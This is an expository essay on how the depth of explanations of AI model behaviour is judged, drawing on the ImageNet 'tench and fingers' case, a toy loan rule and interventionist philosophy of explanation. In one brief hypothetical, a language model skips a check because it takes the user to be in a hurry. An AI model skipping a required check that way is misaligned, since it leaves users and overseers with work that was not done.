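# How the depth of explanations of AI model behaviour is judged

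## What can someone be asking when they ask why a model gave an output?

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour answers a why-question about something the model produced, such as a label on a photograph, a paragraph of text, a refusal or a command to another computer. Philosophers call the thing being explained the explanandum, which for AI models is usually one output and sometimes a pattern of outputs. Many answers to the same question can be true at once. "Because of the word in the third line" and "because of the examples in its training" may both be true, but the person who asked learns very different things from them. An explanation is deeper the more it shows about what the output depends on, and anyone who has to predict or repair a model needs some of that depth.

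### From input to output

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. A photograph enters it as the brightness values of its pixels, and a text enters as numbers that stand for pieces of words. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The last layer of an image classifier gives one score for each label, a final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the label with the highest probability is the output. A language model ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

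A training program, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For image classifiers, the standard examples come from ImageNet, whose most used version holds about 1.2 million photographs under 1,000 labels. Programmers choose the layers and the training procedure, but not what each part of the network ends up doing. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that the parts take on specialised roles that programmers do not usually anticipate.

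Interpretability researchers try to find those roles. A feature is a pattern in the activations that they link to a recognisable concept. Some units, for instance, respond strongly wherever a photograph contains an edge, fur or a hand. A circuit is a set of connected parts that they propose as the mechanism for a behaviour. They test such a proposal by interfering with the network and observing what happens to the output. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. Patching replaces a part's activation with the one it had on another input. Both are interventions, which are deliberate changes to one variable while other influences on the result stay fixed.

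Many language models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text often reads like an explanation of what follows, but it may not describe what led to the answer, because the same network produces the text piece by piece, just as it produces the answer.

### Rather than what?

People who ask "why?" nearly always have an alternative in mind, called the contrast. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story from the philosopher Garfinkel, in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed rather than earning a living. In an everyday example from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That is a good answer if the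 alternative was leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

Another philosopher, Lipton, turned this into a rule, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Miller applies it to a classifier that labels a picture "crow". The beak and feathers contributed to the label, but they don't answer "why crow rather than magpie?" because magpies have both. The white in a magpie's colouring answers the question because it is a difference between the two birds.

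Suppose a classifier outputs "tench" for a photograph of an angler holding a tench, a large yellow-brown fish, and the angler's fingers raised the score for that label. "Because of the fingers" is a good answer to "why tench rather than lionfish?", because people do not normally hold lionfish, which have venomous spines. It does not answer "why tench rather than coho salmon?", because anglers hold up coho salmon too, so a hand in the picture counts in favour of both labels. Something else must separate those two, perhaps the colour of the body.

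Someone can also ask about the difference between two things that happened, such as why this photograph got the label when another photograph of the same fish, under water, did not, or why the classifier output "tench" for the same photograph last month and "coho" after an update. Miller distinguishes these from "rather than" questions, where the alternative is only imagined, because they have to be answered by comparing two actual runs. Someone who asks why the classifier relies on fingers at all, when it could have relied on fins, has changed the explanandum to a pattern of outputs, which can't be explained from a single photograph.

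Temple disputed that contrasts matter this much, arguing that "why P rather than Q?" is only a roundabout way of asking "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that answering the compound question would require full accounts of both why P happened and why Q did not, which is far more than the person asking wanted, since they wanted to know only what made the difference. This reply is strong for neural networks. In a sense, we already have a full account of why the classifier output "tench", consisting of every weight and every activation, but hardly anyone who asks the question wants it.

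### Four true answers about one fish

The tench example comes from Wieland Brendel's work at the University of Tübingen. In an ordinary network, the effect of one part of the image on an activation depends on many other parts, which makes it very hard to say what each contributed. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, therefore built a classifier without that dependence. Their BagNet divides an image 224 pixels wide into patches of at most 33 by 33 pixels, scores each patch separately, and averages the scores. They then searched ImageNet's validation photographs, which are kept separate from the training photographs, for the patches that gave the most evidence for each label. For "tench", these were often fingers in front of a greenish background. They noticed that the photographs typically show the fish held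 up "like a trophy".

The story has since become popular, and AI Weirdness' *When data is messy* (2020) tells it as a case of a network that "assumes the fingers are part of the fish". That version leaves out that a BagNet scores small patches one at a time and so cannot use the outline of a whole fish. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) provided separate evidence for ordinary classifiers in the same month, by examining InceptionV1, a widely used network that is not limited to small patches. So "the classifier that recognises a tench by the fingers" is several classifiers trained on the same collection of photographs. The question "why did it output 'tench'?" has at least four true answers.

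One answer is a heatmap that colours each region of the photograph by how much it added to the "tench" score. In a BagNet the heatmap is exact because the final score is the average of the patch scores, so a reader can work out how far the score would fall if a given patch were removed. For other networks, researchers have to estimate the map. A reader can learn from either kind of map which region to paint over to lower that photograph's score, but nothing about the next photograph.

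The answer "the fingers" names what the coloured pixels have in common, so it begins to cover photographs that nobody has tested. It predicts that the model will be more likely to label other fish "tench" when a hand is in the picture. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader version of this error. In some networks, a fish pictured with a person tends to receive one of six labels, including "tench", whose photographs often include people. The answer also suggests an easy change, cropping out the hand.

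*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) reports in its appendix how one classifier labelled photographs of tench from a web search. It was correct for 40 out of 40 photographs of tench in people's hands, 39 out of 40 in a net, and 35 out of 40 under water. The fingers help, but that classifier can usually recognise a tench without them. A reader who took "it recognises the fish by the fingers" to mean that it needs the fingers would usually be wrong about its output for photographs without them.

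The third answer describes the computation between the fingers and the label. In the early layers of InceptionV1, Hohman and colleagues found units that respond to fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. Units for fish bodies and scales first appear in a middle layer, and even these respond only to the body, not to an eye, a face or a fin. A feature that the researchers named "hands holding fish" combines the two groups and contributes to the "tench" score. For lionfish, they found no people units.

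Knowing the route makes it possible to change the network and leave the photograph alone. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, show how, with labels such as "hummingbird", which a bird feeder can trigger with no bird in sight. They write the score of a label for an image x as a sum,

f(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one pattern in the last layer before the scores. If α₂ turns out to track bird feeders, they replace it with zero whenever it is positive and keep it when it is negative. The feeder can then no longer raise the score, and nobody has to retrain anything. Someone who had found the corresponding pattern for hands could treat "tench" in the same way. The heatmap and the word "fingers" do not say where in the network to cut.

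The last answer points to the training photographs. According to *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), a large fraction of the training images for "tench" show anglers presenting their catch to the camera. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) found that 61.6% of the validation photographs of tench and four other fish that people like to catch include humans, compared with 24.6% for all the fish labels together. If this is right, other models trained on the same photographs should also associate hands with tench. AI Weirdness reports that an image generator trained on ImageNet, when asked for a tench, draws people with exaggerated pink fingers around something green and speckled that has no clear head or tail.

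The photographs also show how the training data could be changed before training again, by discarding or downweighting the pictures with anglers or by adding pictures of tench swimming. This is slow, and Neuhaus and colleagues judged the relabelling it would require across ImageNet infeasible, so they changed the score instead. The photographs also don't fully explain how a given network behaves. Kauffmann and colleagues compared classifiers that had all learned their labels from the same fish photographs, and some relied on the people in the picture much more than others. The training method is therefore part of the cause, along with the data.

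Newer models still have this problem. *SpurLens* (2025) lists five models that take both images and text, and in each, recognition of tench varied with the surroundings by 5.3 to 22 percentage points. Nets, docks, reeds and fishing rods mattered most.

### Plausible, faithful, deep

A person can judge any of these answers by its plausibility, faithfulness and depth, and an answer can do well on one but poorly on another. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to the reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes the process that produced the output. Depth is how much it shows about what the output depends on, and how wide a range of changed conditions it stays correct under. Buijsman (2022) treats depth more formally in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, in terms of the what-if questions an explanation can answer.

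An explanation can be plausible without being true or helping anyone predict what the model will do. Suppose someone says that InceptionV1 recognised a tench by its small eye and rounded fins. An angler would find this convincing, but it is false, since Hohman and colleagues found no units for eyes or fins on the way to the label. Covering the fins would probably not make the score collapse either.

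A BagNet heatmap for a single photograph is the reverse case. It is exactly faithful, but it is not deep, because it explains nothing about the model's output for any other picture. It is also not plausible to someone who knows nothing about trophy photographs, because a heatmap that is brightest on a thumb looks to them like a software fault.

It is harder to picture an explanation that is deep but neither faithful nor convincing. Suppose an engineer fits a separate formula, several hundred terms long, to the classifier's outputs, and it still predicts the "tench" score correctly when someone removes the hand, swaps the fish or recolours the background. The formula shows what the output depends on across a wide range of changes to the photograph. But it isn't faithful, because it calculates the score differently from the network, and its hundreds of unexplained terms would not convince a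 reader. This is possible because two different calculations can agree under every change to the photograph. A formula might have to match the network's calculation if it also had to stay correct when parts of the network were ablated, but this one cannot predict the effects of ablation.

"Because of the fingers", on its own, is a one-step explanation. It names an immediate cause, but not what produced that cause or how it led to the output. It leaves out the anglers' photographs, which gave fingers their influence, and the intermediate step, "hands holding fish". One-step explanations are common for language models too. For example, suppose a model's chain of thought contains a remark that the user is in a hurry, and the model then skips a check. The explanation "it skipped the check because it took the user to be in a hurry" may be true, but it leaves open where the remark came from and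 whether the model would have skipped the check without it.

Kästner and Crook describe how CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. A heatmap that highlights the paper is correct, but it does not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond to both images and written words, which let them predict how other written labels would affect CLIP's output.

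## What makes one explanation deeper than another?

Researchers used CLIP's units for written words to predict how other paper labels would affect the model. Nobody could have predicted this from a heatmap of one apple. Philosophers of science have a general account of this difference, called interventionism, which they developed with examples from physics and biology. It holds that to explain something is to show how it would change if someone intervened on its causes. James Woodward, its best-known defender, sets a low minimum standard for explanations, and those that meet it can differ in depth.

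### The least an explanation needs

Suppose a bank uses a model that looks at two numbers, an applicant's yearly income and total debt, both in thousands. It approves the loan if

income − 2 × debt ≥ 20.

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 gets a result of 40 − 30 = 10, so the model refuses the loan.

Buijsman quotes the minimal conditions for explaining such an outcome from Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). The explanation needs a generalisation that relates changes in some variable X to changes in the outcome Y, and a statement of X's actual value. Both must be at least approximately true, and the generalisation must give the actual outcome for that value. There must also be at least one intervention on X that would change the outcome, and for which the generalisation gives the correct new outcome.

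The explanation "At a debt of 15, the model approves incomes of 50 or more, and yours is 40" meets these conditions, because raising the income to 50 would turn the refusal into an approval. The change has to be an intervention, which means it must affect the outcome only through income. If the applicant finds a better-paid job and borrows money for a car to drive there, both income and debt change, so the new result does not show the effect of income alone.

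The requirement that some change would make a difference to the outcome excludes many true statements. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss an old example of a man named Jones who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. It is true that men who take the pills do not get pregnant, but this cannot explain why Jones did not, because he would not have got pregnant without them either.

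On the other hand, the generalisation does not have to be a law of nature, and it may have exceptions. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is an equation for the height of a plant,

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U,

where U stands for unknown influences. If it correctly predicts roughly how much taller this plant would have grown with a little more water or fertiliser, it helps to explain the plant's height. They add that such an explanation is shallow.

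### From Galileo's law to Newton's

Hitchcock and Woodward measure depth by invariance, which means staying correct when someone intervenes to change the conditions. In their general form, an explanation derives Y = g(x₁, …, xₙ) from the values of some variables, X₁ = x₁ to Xₙ = xₙ, and a generalisation, Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ). The wider the range of changes under which the generalisation still gives the right Y, the more what-if questions a person can answer with it, and the deeper the explanation.

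Only changes to the thing being explained count when judging how deep an explanation is. For example, one circuit of nerve cells might be present in animals from snails to humans, and another in a single species of snail. A description of the widespread circuit applies to many more animals, but that doesn't make it deeper if both descriptions stay correct under the same changes to the circuit.

They then list seven ways in which one generalisation can be more invariant than another, with falling objects as the main example. Galileo's law relates the height h in metres from which an object falls to the time t in seconds that it takes:

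h = 4.9t².

Newton's laws of motion and gravity give, for heights that are small compared with the planet,

h = ½ (GM/R²) t²,

where M and R are the planet's mass and radius and G is a constant of nature. With Earth's mass and radius, the part before t² comes to about 4.9, so the two formulas agree about a stone dropped from a tower.

One generalisation can improve on another by being more accurate over the same range, as when someone measures the 4.9 in the free-fall law d = 4.9t² more precisely for one location. It can also hold over a wider range of the same variable. Newton's laws of motion are accurate only at speeds far below that of light, while special relativity is also accurate at higher speeds. If two generalisations have ranges that overlap only in part, Hitchcock and Woodward think it may be reasonable to prefer a generalisation that covers both increases and decreases from the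 actual value over one that covers only decreases.

The range must also have no gaps close to the actual value. They construct a deliberately absurd version of Galileo's law,

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = 4.9t².

The product is zero at the heights h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, so the formula is correct there but wrong just above and below each one. They compare the formula to a broken watch that is right twice a day, and they do not count it as an explanation at all. An explanation of a neural network that someone has checked only on a few chosen inputs could likewise be right on those inputs and wrong on others.

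How someone makes the change can also matter. The plant equation uses the total amount of water, but a gardener who pours all the extra water on the last day of the season will not get a much taller plant. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water would stay correct for more ways of watering.

The remaining two ways concern background conditions, meaning everything that the generalisation does not mention. Galileo's law would fail if someone dropped the stone on Mars, and it seems that a deeper law should be less sensitive to such conditions. Insensitivity to irrelevant conditions does not make a generalisation explanatory, because almost any generalisation stays correct when, for example, the price of tea in China changes. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that a generalisation becomes less sensitive to the conditions that matter by including them as variables. Galileo's law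 leaves out Earth's mass and radius, but Newton's formula contains both. Putting in the values for Mars shows that a stone that falls 20 metres in 2 seconds on Earth would take a little over 3 seconds there. Hitchcock and Woodward call including such conditions as variables perhaps the most fundamental way in which one explanation can be deeper than another.

Just stating the condition does not have the same effect. "On a planet with Earth's mass and radius, h = 4.9t²" has fewer exceptions than Galileo's law, but it still gives no fall time for any other planet. The formula has to include mass and radius as variables, so that it shows how the fall time depends on them.

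Depth in this sense can conflict with accuracy. A theory of plant physiology would show how a plant's height depends on many more variables than a simple equation includes, but the equation might predict height better in the field it was fitted to. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore say that depth is "not one-dimensional".

### Why more history is not enough

The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. This suggests that an explanation becomes deeper as it includes more of that history. For example, someone could tell the refused applicant that the debt came from buying a car, that the old car had broken down, and that a mechanic had missed a leak.

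Hitchcock and Woodward accept that such additions can improve an explanation, whether they go further back or fill in steps between a cause and its effect. They picture an event's causal history as lines running up a page to the event at the top, so these additions extend the explanation vertically. But they argue that Lewis's account leaves out a horizontal dimension, which is how fully the explanation shows how the effect depends on the cause at each step.

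On Lewis's original theory of causation, "the debt caused the refusal" means roughly that there would have been no refusal without the debt. This answers one what-if question, but the applicant still does not know whether paying off 2 thousand would be enough (it would not, because the debt has to fall to 10 thousand). Adding that the car caused the debt and the leak caused the purchase answers two more questions of the same kind, but not how much debt is too much. Similarly, chaining one-step explanations together gives a longer history of a model's output, but may still not show how the output would change if the causes were different.

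In 2000, Lewis revised his theory to define a cause as something whose variations would lead to variations in the effect. Hitchcock and Woodward say this is very close to their own notion, and that Lewis could have used it to measure depth much as they do. They suspected he would not, because he had denied that general laws are part of an explanation.

### Three answers for a refused applicant

The bank could give the applicant a single counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "with an income of 50, you would have passed." It could tell the applicant the cut-off, that "at a debt of 15, you need an income of at least 50." Or it could give the full rule. All three explanations are true, but each lets the applicant answer more what-if questions than the one before.

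| What would the model do if … | Single counterfactual | Cut-off at debt 15 | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| income were 50 and debt 15? | approve | approve | approve |
| income were 45 and debt 15? | no answer | refuse | refuse |
| income were 70 and debt 15? | no answer | approve | approve |
| income were 40 and debt 10? | no answer | no answer | approve |
| income were 50 and debt 20? | no answer | no answer | refuse |
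| the bank had trained it on other loans? | no answer | no answer | no answer |

The cut-off is deeper than the single counterfactual because it covers a range of incomes. The full rule is deeper still because it treats debt as a variable, whereas the cut-off applies only when the debt is 15. Newton's formula is deeper than Galileo's law for the same reason. This matters to an applicant who hears only the single counterfactual, raises their income to 50, and meanwhile borrows another 5 thousand. Their result is 50 − 40 = 10, the same as before, so the model refuses again.

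Buijsman argues that a counterfactual on its own is not really an explanation, and seems like one only when people can guess the generalisation behind it. Most people who hear "with an income of 50, you would have passed" assume that any higher income would pass too. In this model they are right, but a neural network could treat income in a more complicated way, and the counterfactual doesn't show whether it does. Buijsman contrasts two statements about a window broken by a baseball. "It would not have broken if the ball had been slower" is helpful because everyone knows roughly how a ball's speed affects whether glass breaks. "It would not have broken if the Earth had been heavier" may also be true, since a heavy enough Earth would have pulled the ball down before it reached the window, but few people would find it helpful without knowing how the Earth's mass affects the ball's path.

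LORE, a tool that explains individual decisions, has a related problem. In an example Buijsman discusses, it gives a rule for refusing a clerk under 26 with no car and an income of 800, and adds separately that an income above 900 would lead to approval. The explanation leaves the outcome at an income of 850 unclear, because no single rule covers both the refusal and the approval. Buijsman also cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which people who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision predicted a system's behaviour no better than people who saw no explanation.

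### Applying the account to AI models

Buijsman adapts Woodward's conditions to AI. A generalisation G explains a model b's output for an input X₁ if G(X₁) is within a chosen margin of b(X₁), and if G is also within that margin for at least one other input X₂ for which b gives a different output. The causes here are the model's inputs, even where this reverses the order of causes in the world. A flagpole causes its shadow, but if a program calculates the flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the shadow's length explains the program's output.

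By this definition, most heatmaps are not yet explanations. They show which pixels mattered, but not what the model would have done with different ones. Buijsman still finds them useful for detecting errors and for suggesting generalisations, as the highlighted fingers did for the tench. A BagNet's heatmap arguably counts as an explanation, because it shows the effect of removing a patch.

A complete table of inputs and outputs is a harder case. It answers every what-if question about the input, so no explanation could be deeper if depth depended only on how many of those questions an explanation answers. For the loan model, a table of whole-number incomes from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50 would have 101 × 51 = 5,151 rows. Every row would be correct, but the applicant would learn much more from the rule. For a network that classifies photographs, nobody could write the table down.

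Buijsman thinks the table lacks abstraction. Suppose a trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "It pecked because the card was red" is a better explanation than "it pecked because the card was scarlet". One variable is more abstract than another if its actual value follows from the other's but not the reverse. For example, a scarlet card must be red, but a red card need not be scarlet. By this definition, the loan rule uses a more abstract variable than the table does. An income of 40 and a debt of 15 imply that income minus twice debt is 10, but a result of 10 doesn't imply that income and debt, because an income of 30 and a debt of 10 also give it. The rule shows that the model treats these two applicants alike, which is hard to see in a table with thousands of rows.

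An explanation can also be too abstract. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, imagines that the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with electricity. "It pecked because of red, food, a tickle or electricity" is more abstract than "because of red", but it is a worse explanation. Buijsman therefore also requires specificity, which he takes from the philosopher Blanchard. Roughly, an explanation should leave out factors that could vary without making a difference in this case. While the red card is in view, the pigeon pecks with or without food, so the explanation should not mention food.

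Buijsman's other two criteria are accuracy, which he measures by the average squared error of G's predictions, and breadth, which includes the number of models that G covers. The explanation that "fingers and tench went together in the training photographs, so relying on fingers was the easiest way to reduce errors" applies to many classifiers. Buijsman points out that the same pattern could explain why a recruitment system rejects women who apply for engineering jobs. A small decision tree that covers more models might therefore be a better explanation than a larger, slightly more accurate one that covers only one model.

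This seems to conflict with Hitchcock and Woodward, who hold that a generalisation does not become deeper by applying to other systems. Buijsman responds by treating the model itself as one of the variables. A classifier trained on slightly different photographs is strictly another model, but someone who asks what this classifier would have done after different training needs to know about it. Extending this to everything the generalisation covers would be misleading, because the fish classifier would not have become the recruitment system if its photographs had been different. Covering the recruitment system may therefore make the generalisation more useful elsewhere without making it a deeper explanation of the fish classifier. Buijsman agrees that only relevant models should count, but leaves open which ones are relevant.

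### Who chooses the variables?

Franklin-Hall's objection goes beyond the tickled pigeon case. Woodward had proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, so that each value of the cause goes with its own value of the effect. This was meant to favour "red" over "scarlet", but Franklin-Hall shows that whether "scarlet" passes depends on the alternative it is paired with. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" fails, since the pigeon also pecks at crimson. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" passes, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. "Red" and "not red" also passes, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer it to "scarlet" and "cyan". Woodward later accepted that his wording was inadequate and revised it.

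One could also require the values to cover every way the effect might come about. "Red" would then be better than "scarlet", but "red, food, a tickle or electricity" would be better still. By the same standard, an ecologist who explains a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers should instead cite "foxes, a flood, hunters, influenza or an earthquake". Franklin-Hall says that explanations at this high a level suffer from "explanatory hypoxia".

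Preferring causes that work under many background conditions does not solve the problem either, because anyone can write those conditions into the variable, as in "red in good light with a working optic nerve, or food in moving air, or …". Then no condition outside the variable can disrupt the relationship. For the loan, the explanation would become "the application was in one of the states that lead to refusal". This holds under all conditions and covers every possible refusal, but the applicant learns nothing from it.

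Buijsman's specificity requirement rejects these explanations, but its results also depend on how someone describes the situation. Suppose the pigeon faces two cards, one scarlet and one crimson. Each can be present or absent independently of the other, and while the scarlet card is there, removing the crimson one makes no difference. The definition then favours "a scarlet card" over "a red card", the opposite of the intended result.

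Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need to limit which variables they allow, and considers two ways to do so. A metaphysical limit would admit only natural properties, but it is unclear how to identify these except by copying what scientists already use. The philosopher Campbell proposed a practical limit, which would favour variables that people can currently manipulate. This may work for loan applicants, who can change their debt. The practical limit excludes much less inside a neural network, where researchers can set any combination of activations to any values.

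### Does the lowest level always win?

Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, argues that on Hitchcock and Woodward's account, fundamental physics gives the deepest explanation of everything, because its laws hold under every physically possible change. In his example, someone pulls back the piston in a cylinder of gas and the pressure falls. A physicist could in principle explain the new pressure by following about 6 × 10²³ molecules through all their collisions, or could use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure and volume to the amount of gas and its temperature.

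Woodward had claimed that the molecular explanation, unlike the gas law, does not show under what conditions the pressure would have been different. Weslake replies that it does, because the laws for the molecules also determine what would happen from any other starting point. If the gas law is nevertheless the better explanation, its advantage cannot be that it answers more what-if questions. Weslake therefore treats abstraction as a virtue in its own right. He considers this compatible with interventionism, since Hitchcock and Woodward never claimed to have listed every dimension of depth. The *Introduction* to the volume *Levels of Explanation* calls his view that higher-level explanations can be better close to orthodoxy among philosophers of explanation.

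The same argument applies to neural networks, with the weights in place of the laws for molecules. With the weights and enough computing time, anyone can find out what the network would do on any input and after any ablation or patch. If depth depended only on the range of what-if questions an explanation lets people answer, no feature or circuit could be a deeper explanation than the weights.

Michael Strevens reaches a similar preference for abstraction by a different method. According to a review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the method starts with a set of true statements about causes that together entail the event. It then makes them more abstract and drops whatever made no difference to whether the event occurred. In the loan example, the exact income of 40 and debt of 15 would drop out, leaving only the fact that income minus twice debt was below 20. The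 result should be the best combination of generality, accuracy and cohesion. A set of statements is cohesive if all the situations it covers involve similar causal processes. This would exclude "red, food, a tickle or electricity", since these cause pecking through very different processes.

The reviewers object that Strevens does not say how to measure generality, accuracy or cohesion, or how much of one is worth giving up for another. They add that his standard, which trades accuracy for generality, might even favour Woodward's account over his own, because Woodward's is simpler, more general and perhaps only slightly less accurate.

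### When ranges cannot be ranked

Comparing ranges of invariance is also difficult. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, a conference abstract, points out that depth cannot be measured by counting the interventions under which a generalisation holds. A driver can shift into third gear with infinitely many slightly different hand movements, and a generalisation that holds for one will hold for infinitely many others. Every explanation that meets the minimal conditions therefore covers infinitely many interventions, so counting would make them all equally deep. The abstract also argues against ranking explanations by the importance or variety of the what-if questions they answer. One generalisation about why some water froze may answer questions that are no more important and less varied than those another answers, and still be the better explanation because it names a cause that fits the effect.

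In the loan example, we can compare depth without counting cases. The full rule is deeper than the cut-off because it covers everything the cut-off covers and more, even though both cover infinitely many incomes. We can't compare explanations this way when neither range contains the other. For example, "at a debt of 15, you need an income of at least 50" and "at an income of 40, your debt must be at most 10" are both true, but the first covers changes in income and the second covers changes in debt. Neither is deeper, though an applicant who cannot earn more will find the statement about debt more useful.

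Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, acknowledge that comparisons may be impossible when ranges are separate or only partly overlap. They also argue that Hitchcock and Woodward overlooked a virtue they call guidance, which an explanation has when it makes a necessary condition explicit. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is better in this way than "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease", because other cholesterol is largely harmless. Other explanations are better because they have what the paper calls breadth, meaning that they hold in more circumstances. Pregnancy can cause a blood clot in the lungs by causing thrombosis, but so can smoking, so "thrombosis caused it" holds in more circumstances than "pregnancy caused it".

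On Hitchcock and Woodward's measure, explanations that give more guidance are deeper, but the measure cannot rank the two statements about the blood clot, because what would have happened without the pregnancy is a different question from what would have happened without the thrombosis. The example also shows that an immediate cause can have an advantage over a more distant one, since tracing the causes further back adds history but may lead to a generalisation that holds in fewer circumstances.

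### Virtues for explanations of mechanisms

Philosophers mostly developed these criteria for explanations that people already accept as true. Interpretability researchers often do not know whether an explanation is true, and two teams can propose incompatible mechanisms for the same model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore collect properties they regard as signs of truth, which they call explanatory virtues.

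Before comparing virtues, they require an explanation to meet four conditions of validity. It must be about the network itself, rather than, for instance, the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities. It must refer to things that really exist in the network and make predictions that could turn out to be false. Finally, it must give a continuous causal chain from the cause to the behaviour. "Heat made the atoms vibrate more, which increased the distance between them, which made the rod longer" gives such a chain, whereas "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" only cites a general rule.

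These conditions are mainly about faithfulness and testability. They would exclude the separate formula from the tench example, even if it answered many what-if questions, because it predicted the classifier's score without describing how the classifier calculated it. The causal chain contributes to depth, because someone who knows the intermediate steps can ask what would happen if one of them were different. But a continuous chain is not enough for a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a complete record of a network's calculation on one input meets all four conditions, but they consider it a poor explanation because it is as complex as the network and treats every input separately.

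The record lacks simplicity, which they consider one of the most important virtues. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity, based on the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Simplicity makes an explanation easier to use, and they argue that it is also a sign of truth, but a simpler explanation isn't necessarily deeper. For example, "With an income of 50, you would have passed" is simpler than the full loan rule but much shallower.

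Another virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. The myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter can be tested, and it fails, since Australia has summer while Greece has winter. But even before that test, someone could have replaced Demeter with another god without changing any prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis cannot be swapped for something else so easily. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with the formula

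hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit to it lowers this value.

Suppose an auditor has 100 of the bank's past decisions. The auditor assigns a probability of 0.99 to each decision that an explanation gets right and 0.01 to each that it gets wrong, and measures everything in bits. The full rule gets all 100 right, so its log accuracy is 100 × log₂ 0.99, or about −1.5 bits. If the auditor changes the threshold from 20 to 22 and five predictions become wrong, the value falls by about 33 bits. If the auditor adds an exception for people named Smith, which takes 20 bits to write, the value falls by 20 bits because there were no errors to correct. But if an equally long exception corrected five errors in some other rule, the value would rise by about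 13 bits, the 33 gained in accuracy minus the 20 added in length, so that rule would not be hard to vary.

Being hard to vary does not guarantee depth either, because the formula uses only observed data. Suppose that everyone the model refused in those 100 cases happened to live in one district, and everyone it approved lived elsewhere. "The model refuses people from that district" is short, fits every decision, and might get worse with every edit. Yet the model would still refuse an applicant who moved out of the district. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement of a causal chain should exclude this explanation, but the formula would not. The formula would track depth better if its data included the results of interventions.

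Unification is the virtue of connecting observations that seemed unrelated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure it by how much more probable an explanation makes the observations together than it would if it treated each one separately. They find that research on circuits does poorly on unification, since researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and rarely examine how circuits combine or reappear in other tasks. Unification only partly tracks depth. If one feature explains several behaviours of the same network, a researcher can predict what changing that feature will do to all of them. Showing that the same circuit exists in other networks gives the explanation wider scope, but Hitchcock and Woodward would not call it deeper for that reason. Unification can also mislead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an analysis by Wojtowicz and DeDeo, who found that conspiracy theories often connect an unusual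 number of facts but are very complex as a result.

The virtue closest to depth is fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it accounts for data that nobody had when it was proposed. For example, Einstein's general relativity predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's observations during the eclipse of 1919 agreed. If the new data resemble the old, fruitfulness shows only that the explanation did not fit the first set by luck. If the new data come from changed conditions, such as unusual inputs or a network with a part removed, success is direct evidence that the explanation is invariant over a wider range of conditions.

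## How well do people judge the depth of an explanation?

Finding out whether an explanation stays correct under changed conditions requires changing the conditions and looking at the result, which readers rarely do. They usually go by a sense of having understood, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that this sense is often disconnected from understanding, which is an ability. For example, a person who understands the bank's loan rule can work out what happens to an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20. Psychologists measure this ability by counting how many such questions people answer correctly. That count is measured understanding, while felt understanding is people's own rating of how well they understand.

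### Rate, explain, rate again

The best-known evidence that people overrate their understanding comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University, who published *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* in 2002. They called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenters taught participants to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, answered a question that required knowing this, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding of these items again, and the new ratings were lower.

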